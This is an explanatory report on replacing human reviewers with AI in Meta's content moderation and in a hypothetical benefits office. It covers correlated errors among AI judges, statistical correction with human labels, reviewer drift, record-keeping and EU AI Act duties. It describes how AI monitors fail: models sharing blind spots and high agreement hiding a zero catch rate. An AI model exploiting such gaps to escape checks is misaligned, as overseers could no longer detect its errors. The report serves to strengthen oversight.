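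The change came faster than that timetable suggests. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises that report, Meta aimed to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The plan concerns review tasks, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff. Contractors lost work first. Meta (2026) also reported that job cuts in May affected about 8,000 of its own employees across the whole company.

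In November, Meta employees told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, then found that Meta had disbanded them. Someone who notices that the software keeps misreading a slang word may therefore have nobody to warn. The employees also said that the AI often removed legitimate posts because it misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting such mistakes fixed.

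*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. Like complaints, this count depends on who comes forward, so part of the rise may be due to the group becoming better known.

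Meta rejected the criticism, denying political bias and pointing out that users can appeal. It said its latest tests showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Both accounts could be accurate. A system that makes fewer mistakes overall may still make more in a language it handles badly, and the average would not show this.

### What the 13% is measured against

To count mistakes, someone has to decide the right answer for every post in the test. Meta did not say in its statement to the Guardian who had done this, how many posts the tests covered or in which languages. The same two percentages had appeared months earlier in coverage of the Financial Times report. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* attributes them to tests since March. The "latest tests" in November may have produced exactly the same results, or Meta may have been quoting the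 old figures.

Meta's own publications show how sensitive such figures are to labelling. At the end of 2025, its estimate of how often Instagram users saw adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase of about half to better training for reviewers and changes in their procedures, which affected how they labelled the sample. If a labelling change of that size affected human and AI decisions differently, it could easily outweigh a 13% difference between them.

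Meta also said it had started using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. The company attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if AI also labelled some of the sample, part of the fall could be due to the change in labelling.

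An invented example shows how AI labels can affect a comparison. In a test of 1,000 posts, a company's staff misjudge 100 and its new system misjudges 87, which is 13% fewer. The company then stops paying experts to label the posts and uses a second AI model, which mislabels 90. The new system also misjudges 50 of those 90, but the staff misjudge only 20 of them. The test counts a mistake whenever a decision differs from the label.

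| Labels | Staff's apparent mistakes | System's apparent mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 87 | 13% fewer |
| From the second model | 150 | 77 | 49% fewer |

The system looks far better than before, although it makes the same decisions. The 50 mistakes it shares with the second model are no longer counted, and the staff lose a point whenever they are right and the second model is wrong.

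Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this bias in practice in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. The grades understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

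Comparisons between AI and human reviewers also become less reliable as a company loses reviewers. Those who remain may be overworked and make more mistakes, which would make the AI look better. Once they have all gone, the company can compare its current AI only with people who judged different posts in an earlier year. Training data also becomes outdated. heise reports that Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals, and fewer reviewers will make fewer new decisions to train on. Some employees complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which the company denies.

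### When different models make the same mistake

A common remedy is to have several models review each case so that one might catch what another misses. This works well only if their mistakes are largely unrelated. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

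The pattern was stronger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the problem as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, then

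Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

On the main dataset φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous even to people, so not every error was a clear mistake.

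Using models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that with one of their methods, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear advantage to mixing model families after accounting for differences in the models' ability.

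A pair of models can also be independent at one task but not at another. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Google's Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the two models across 62 other tasks. The benefits office would therefore have to measure the correlation on its own claims, which requires human labels.

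### Two AI reviewers in the benefits office

Suppose the office gives every refusal to two AI reviewers. Each catches 70% of the 4,000 wrongful refusals, as the human reviewers did, and misses the other 1,200. If their misses were unrelated, the second would miss 30% of the 1,200 that the first missed, leaving 360 that neither caught.

But both models read only the claimant's file, and 600 of the wrongful refusals depend on facts that are not in it, such as the dates of work at the cannery. Both models miss all 600. Each also misses 600 of the other 3,400, and if those misses are unrelated, the models share about 106 of them. In total, both miss the same 706 or so people, almost twice as many as the simple calculation gives.

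Gorbett and colleagues give a general formula. If the reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are both 0.3 and ρ is 0.41, close to the average correlation that Kohli measured. The formula gives 17.6% of the 4,000, which is again about 706. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this to about 620. Adding more could not bring it below 600, though one official who telephones the cannery could.

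Comparing the two reviewers' findings would not reveal the problem either, because a capture-recapture estimate would put the total at 3,400 and miss the same 600 people. The danger is greatest when the reviewers share their blind spot with the program that made the decision, because then all three agree and nobody has a reason to open the file.

### Correcting an AI reviewer with human labels

An AI reviewer that makes mistakes can still help estimate the deployed system's error rate if people check some of its work. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the AI reviewer judges every case, people judge a random sample of them, and the difference between the two sets of judgments in the sample is used to correct the reviewer's total.

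Say one of the AI reviewers marks 3,060 of the 30,000 refusals as wrongful. It has caught 2,800 real errors and raised 260 false alarms, but the office does not know this. Officials re-examine a random 600 refusals and find 80 wrongful ones. The model had marked 61 of those 600 as wrongful, so it undercounted by 19:

Corrected total = 3,060 + 30,000 × (80 − 61) ÷ 600 = 4,010

The combined method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3,500 to 4,500. The officials' 600 labels alone would have given an interval of about 3,200 to 4,800, and the officials would have had to read roughly 1,450 files to match the combined method's precision.

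The corrected total will still leave out the cannery cases if the officials cannot recognise them either. It also does not identify the roughly 1,200 people the model missed, except for those in the sample.

If the office uses the same human labels to correct an estimate and to measure its accuracy, the estimate will look more accurate than it is. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) derives an adjustment for this bias.

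In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied methods that use a few good labels to correct many AI judgements. According to Kohli's summary, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the AI judge is no more capable than the system it evaluates. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

The AI reviewer above saves more than half because it is wrong about only 4.9% of the refusals, while the program it checks is wrong about 13.3%. If the reviewer were also wrong about 13.3%, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, 600 officials' labels combined with its judgements in the best possible way would be only as useful as about 730 labels without it. An office that already uses the best available model to decide its claims has no better one to review them, so it can expect these smaller savings.

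An office that only wants to know whether a new version of its program is worse than the old one can save more labeling. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) runs both versions on the same cases and asks people to label only those on which they differ, because cases decided the same way cannot make either version better than the other. If the versions differ on 5% of claims, this takes roughly a twentieth of the labels. An AI judge can help choose which disagreements people should examine, and a bad judge wastes their time but doesn't invalidate the result. But if both versions refuse the cannery workers, nobody looks at those claims. The office would learn that the new version is no worse, but not how often both versions are wrong.

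### When the AI reviewer changes

An AI reviewer that worked well last year may not work well now. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and heise reports that it told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Any error rate measured with Gemini would have to be measured again with Muse Spark. Rewording a reviewer's instructions can also change its results. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of software that writes medical notes, in which an AI judge checked possible errors. The judge confirmed 9.3% of them with one instruction and 79.0% with another.

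The obvious safeguard is to keep a set of cases that experts have already labelled and give them to the AI reviewer at regular intervals. If its verdicts on the same cases change, the reviewer has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this, but they warn that fixed cases cannot show whether the reviewer still works on the cases arriving now. They would add regular human review of fresh cases. In the benefits office, the two tests would respond differently to different problems:

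| What has happened | Verdicts on fixed cases | Officials' disagreement with the AI reviewer on fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has updated the reviewer's model for the worse | Probably change | Probably rises |
| A new employer reports pay in a way the reviewer misreads | Stay the same | Rises |
| The program makes more errors of a kind the reviewer misses | Stay the same | Rises |
| The program makes more errors of a kind the reviewer catches | Stay the same | Little change, but the reviewer marks more refusals as wrongful |

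An office that used only the fixed cases would not notice any change in the second and third situations. If it used only the fresh cases, it could not easily tell a change in the reviewer from a change in the claims or the program.

Officials also need to examine both the refusals that the AI reviewer accepts and those it rejects. In the example above, the reviewer accepts 26,940 refusals, of which 1,200 are wrongful, and rejects 3,060, of which 260 were correct. If officials read only the rejected refusals, they will find the 260 false alarms but none of the 1,200 wrongful refusals that the reviewer missed, and the reverse is true if they read only the accepted ones. The false alarms matter if the office acts on the reviewer's verdicts automatically, because it will then pay 260 people who are not entitled to the money.

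Sending officials only the cases the AI reviewer flags as doubtful does not solve this, because the reviewer cannot refer an error it fails to detect. Omissions are a common example. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical note that leaves out a doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They cite a test in which eight judge designs were good at detecting additions and alterations but could tell a complete note from one with a fact removed little better than chance.

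A high rate of agreement with people can hide such failures. In an example that Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed, clinicians consider five of 100 notes unsafe. An AI judge passes all five and wrongly fails five safe ones. It agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes, but its catch rate is zero. The office should therefore report the AI reviewer's catch rate as well as how often it agrees with officials.

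The problem can get worse if the office uses the AI reviewer's verdicts to improve its program. Suppose engineers try 20 versions and keep the one whose refusals the reviewer rejects least often. They may have chosen the most accurate version, or the one whose mistakes the reviewer is least able to detect. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent people compare the new version with the old one, without knowing which is which, on cases not used to develop either version.

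These safeguards are not yet routine even in medicine. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen of those studies had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts.

When officials start to disagree with the AI reviewer more often, the office has to investigate the program, the reviewer, its instructions and the incoming claims to find the cause. Switching the reviewer off in the meantime may remove the only remaining check, so the office needs a tested fallback and people who can run it.

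## What must be kept for the loss to be detectable later

Most of the investigator's difficulties in the benefits office come from a few missing facts. If reviewers had written a line or two about each file they opened, and someone had noted when the reviews stopped, the investigator would not have to reconstruct the check from payroll dates and old emails. An office that still has its reviewers can start keeping these records now.

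### The smallest useful record

The record needs five entries for each file a reviewer opens and one more when the check ends. For a cannery worker's claim, they might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer examined | Claim 48213, opened because it looked doubtful; program recommended refusal; pay record and tax office's reply | Work out which cases the check covered, and reopen the same files |
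| Who examined it | Reviewer 7 | Compare reviewers, and find someone to interview |
| For how long | 40 minutes | Distinguish real review from nominal approval |
| What changed | Refusal became a grant | Count overrides for each kind of claim |
| Why | Employer reports a season's pay as one sum | Look for the same fault in later claims |
| When and why the check ended | 31 March; ten posts cut to save money; nobody takes over | Date the change for a before-and-after comparison |

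Reviewers have to make an entry even when they agree with the program. They open 10,000 refusals a year and change 2,800 of them. If they recorded only the changes, an investigator could not tell the 7,200 refusals that reviewers had approved from the 20,000 that nobody had opened. At a minute per file, these entries would take about 167 hours a year, or 1% of the reviewers' working time.

The final entry is easy to forget because the people who know most about the check are leaving, so the manager who approves the change should write it. A check can also shrink without anyone deciding to end it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer whose AI raises output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. If the team still examines 100 decisions a week, its coverage has fallen from 10% to 2%. The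 benefits office should therefore keep a monthly count of all its decisions beside the count of reviews.

Even a complete record contains only the errors that reviewers noticed. It omits the 1,200 wrongful refusals they miss each year, so the office cannot calculate a catch rate from the record alone.

### Why the system's log is no substitute

Most programs already keep a log, an automatic list of events. For the cannery worker's claim, the log might show that the program received the claim at 9:02 and recommended refusal a second later, and that user 7 changed the status to "granted" at 11:40. It would not show the call to the tax office, the reason for the change, or whether user 7 had spent 40 minutes on the file or ten seconds.

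The log is even less informative when a reviewer agrees. If user 7 had read the whole file and found the refusal correct, the log might record only that the letter was released, and it would record the same thing if letters went out automatically. So an office can have a complete log of what its program did and still be unable to show that anyone was checking it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

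The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on the organisations that develop "high-risk" AI systems (providers) and those that use them (deployers). High-risk systems include those that decide who receives public benefits, so the benefits office would be a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result, but they need not show what the verifiers concluded or why.

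The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the automation bias requirement puts too much emphasis on providers and that authorities will find it hard to enforce. An inspector can hardly observe whether a reviewer is "aware" of a bias, but could compare review times and overrides if the deployer had to record them, which Article 14 does not require.

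The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system and to follow the provider's instructions. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The text of Article 19 published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, sets the same minimum for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period, and financial institutions keep their logs under financial-sector rules.

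The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers may supply some of these data.

None of these five articles expressly requires a deployer to record overrides, the reasons for them or the end of a check. A provider could fill much of this gap by building a log with a field for the reviewer's reason, or by calling for the record in its instructions, which deployers must follow. But a provider that does neither may still comply with the wording of the logging rule.

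### When these duties apply

The logging and oversight duties were due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not reword Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

| System | Date for Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding on benefits | 2 December 2027 |
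| New system in a regulated product listed in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Such a system, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The benefits office already uses its program, so it may have until August 2030. Dismissing the reviewers would not necessarily bring that date forward, because the program's design may stay the same.

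Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists Article 72's monitoring duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. The duty may achieve little at first, because it is meant to check continued compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is not due until 2 September 2027.

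### American guidance and medical practice

For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. One workshop participant said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how." Interactions between people and AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean, according to the report, that researchers have neglected them. The report lists such difficulties but does not set rules.

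NIST gives more specific advice in the playbook that accompanies its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, the playbook recommends keeping statistics on human overrides, documenting how much human oversight a system has, and tracking complaints, reported errors and decisions to escalate. This comes closer to a record of the check than anything in the AI Act's five articles. But an override count is ambiguous by itself. The benefits office's 2,800 overrides a year could come from an excellent check on a fairly good program or a poor check on a bad one, so the office also needs labels from a sample of cases.

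Many AI-based healthcare tools lack even a plan for monitoring. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of such tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after release. The figure does not measure how many tools are actually monitored, because a hospital may monitor a tool that came without a plan and a company may never carry out the plan it wrote. A surveillance plan also need not cover the clinicians who check the tool's output.

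### Six months compared with real delays

Suppose the organisations in the earlier cases had all kept good records of their checks but deleted each record after six months. The comparison is hypothetical because the AI Act's duties did not apply to them. A program like Robodebt's, which followed rules written by people, might not count as AI under the Act.

| Case | First decisions affected | When the problem emerged | First records deleted |
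|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's personal assistant | 2026 | Within 60 days | After discovery |
| Robodebt's online system | July 2016 | Complaints surged by December 2016; the scheme ended in June 2020 | January 2017 |
| Cigna's rapid denials | January 2022 | Press reports in 2023 | July 2022 |
| Michigan's fraud findings | October 2013 | Agency stopped automatic findings around August 2015 | April 2014 |
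| Tumours missed in the Swedish screening trial | April 2021 | Up to two years after screening | October 2021 |

Keeping records for six months would have been enough for Wu. In Robodebt, the first records would have disappeared in the month the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, two months before the tribunal ruled against averaging. In Michigan, the records from roughly the first 16 months would have been gone by the time the agency stopped the automatic findings. The agency could still re-examine those cases because it had the claimants' files, but such files do not necessarily show who checked a case the first time.

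An organisation can work out a better period from the slowest evidence it expects to use:

Retention period ≥ longest delay before an error shows + time needed to investigate

If the benefits office relies on tax assessments that arrive up to 18 months after a decision and allows a year to investigate, it should keep its records for at least 30 months.

The amended Act's enforcement rules have a similar mismatch. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms, has five years to act on an infringement. It can also order the companies it supervises to preserve data, but if the order comes in the seventh month, a company may already have lawfully deleted the logs that would show whether there was an infringement.

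### Removing a check so that its effect stays measurable

Before any reviewer leaves, the office should have experienced officials re-examine a random sample of its decisions. The sample should include files the reviewers never opened, and the office should keep both the program's recommendation and the final decision for each case. In 1,000 decisions, the officials would expect to find 40 wrongful refusals by the program, of which the reviewers had corrected 28 and missed 12. This gives an error rate of 4%, an escape rate of 1.2% and a catch rate of 70% (95% confidence interval 55% to 82%). An office can get all three figures from one sample only while the check is running, or if it has kept both the recommendations and the final decisions.

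The office can then remove the reviewers in stages. Suppose it has twelve branches and draws lots to divide them into three groups. The first group loses its reviewers in January and the second in July, while the third keeps them until the office has studied the results. In July, an unrelated change in the claims raises the program's error rate from 4% to 5% everywhere. If the remaining reviewers still catch 70% of wrongful refusals, samples of final decisions would show these escape rates, apart from chance variation:

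| Branches | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 4.0%, no reviewers | 5.0%, no reviewers |
| Second group | 1.2%, with reviewers | 5.0%, no reviewers |
| Third group | 1.2%, with reviewers | 1.5%, with reviewers |

The removal accounts for 3.5 percentage points of the second group's 3.8-point rise in escapes, because escapes also rose by 0.3 points in the third group, which kept its reviewers. A manager who looked only at the second group would blame the removal for the whole rise. The first group had no reviewers in either period, so its rise from 4% to 5% shows that the program is making more mistakes.

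With only twelve branches, chance could still put most of the busy ones in the same group. The office can reduce this risk by sorting them into sets of three similar branches and drawing lots within each set. The early stages may also make the removal look safer than it is, because every branch benefits from the remaining reviewers' warnings until the last group loses its reviewers.

### Keeping 1% of cases under human review

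The office should keep a small amount of human review after the last stage. If it sends a random 1% of decisions to people, they will review 1,000 cases a year. The old reviewers had at most 96 minutes for each file. At that pace, 1,000 cases would take 1,600 hours, or one full-time post instead of the previous ten. Many of the cases will be straightforward grants that take less time. Several people should share the work so that the office does not lose the skill again when one of them retires.

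The sample should contain about 40 wrongful refusals a year, or ten a quarter. If the program's error rate doubled to 8%, the expected number would rise to 20 a quarter. At the old rate, a quarterly total that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A smaller rise, such as from 4% to 5%, is much harder to detect because it would add only ten cases a year, which could easily be chance.

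The retained reviewers will miss some errors too. When the old reviewers opened a file containing a wrongful refusal, they recognised it 87.5% of the time. At that rate, the retained reviewers would find 35 of the 40 wrongful refusals in their sample and estimate the error rate at 3.5%. They would correct only those 35, and the other 3,965 wrongful refusals would take effect. A 1% review measures harm but prevents little of it, so the office also needs a plan for restoring the full check if the review finds too much.

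That plan should include a date for reassessment and a named person responsible for it. The test proposed by Dolin and colleagues is useful here. They compare performance before a change, M₀, with performance afterwards, M₁, and raise an alarm if the evidence supports

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest acceptable decline, chosen in advance. If M is the share of final decisions that are not wrongful refusals, it was 98.8% with the reviewers and is 96% without them. Suppose the office had set τ at one percentage point. With samples of 1,000 decisions from each period, the measured decline would be 2.8 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.3. The whole interval lies above one point, so the office should bring back its reviewers. Without the sample from before the change, it would have no M₀ to use.

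The reassessment has to happen before the old records expire. Some events should trigger it early. The triggers Insurance Thought Leadership suggests include a major change to the model or its data, a jump in overrides, and unusual complaints.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Rao and colleagues list money, staff and the difficulty of hiring qualified people among the barriers to monitoring. They also cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with fast AI systems. A random sample avoids part of this problem, because people can examine the cases later and an office that makes more decisions does not need a larger sample.

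Reviewing a 1% sample is less reliable for small organisations. For an office that makes 2,000 decisions a year, 1% is 20 cases, and at a 4% error rate there is a 44% chance that none of them is a wrongful refusal. Such an office would have to review a much larger share of its decisions or combine its results with those of similar offices, and it may reasonably decide that keeping the check is simpler.

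Privacy is a more difficult objection, because a longer record of reviews contains more about people's earnings, illnesses and family circumstances. The office can reduce the risk by recording only a claim number and a short reason, and leaving the evidence in the claimant's file. It can also delete individual entries when the retention period ends and keep monthly totals indefinitely. Removing names is not always enough. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that times and details of activity could help outsiders identify users, and in a small town an entry about a cannery worker refused on 3 June might identify one person. Deleting the entries protects claimants, but an investigator who has only monthly totals cannot reopen a case.

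Reviewers may object that managers can use the record to watch them, and the pressure that a Cigna doctor described shows that this fear is justified. Reviewers who expect such pressure may also change how they work. They may leave files open while they do something else if managers reward long reviews, or reverse correct decisions if managers reward overrides. The record would then be misleading about the check.

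The office could replace reviewers' names with codes and let an independent auditor hold the key. Managers would see only totals for the whole team, while the auditor could still notice if one log-in approves everything in four seconds. The office should also agree with its staff in advance not to use review times to set individual targets. That agreement would be hard to enforce if the office is already planning to cut their jobs, so the auditor should report to someone other than the manager making the cuts.
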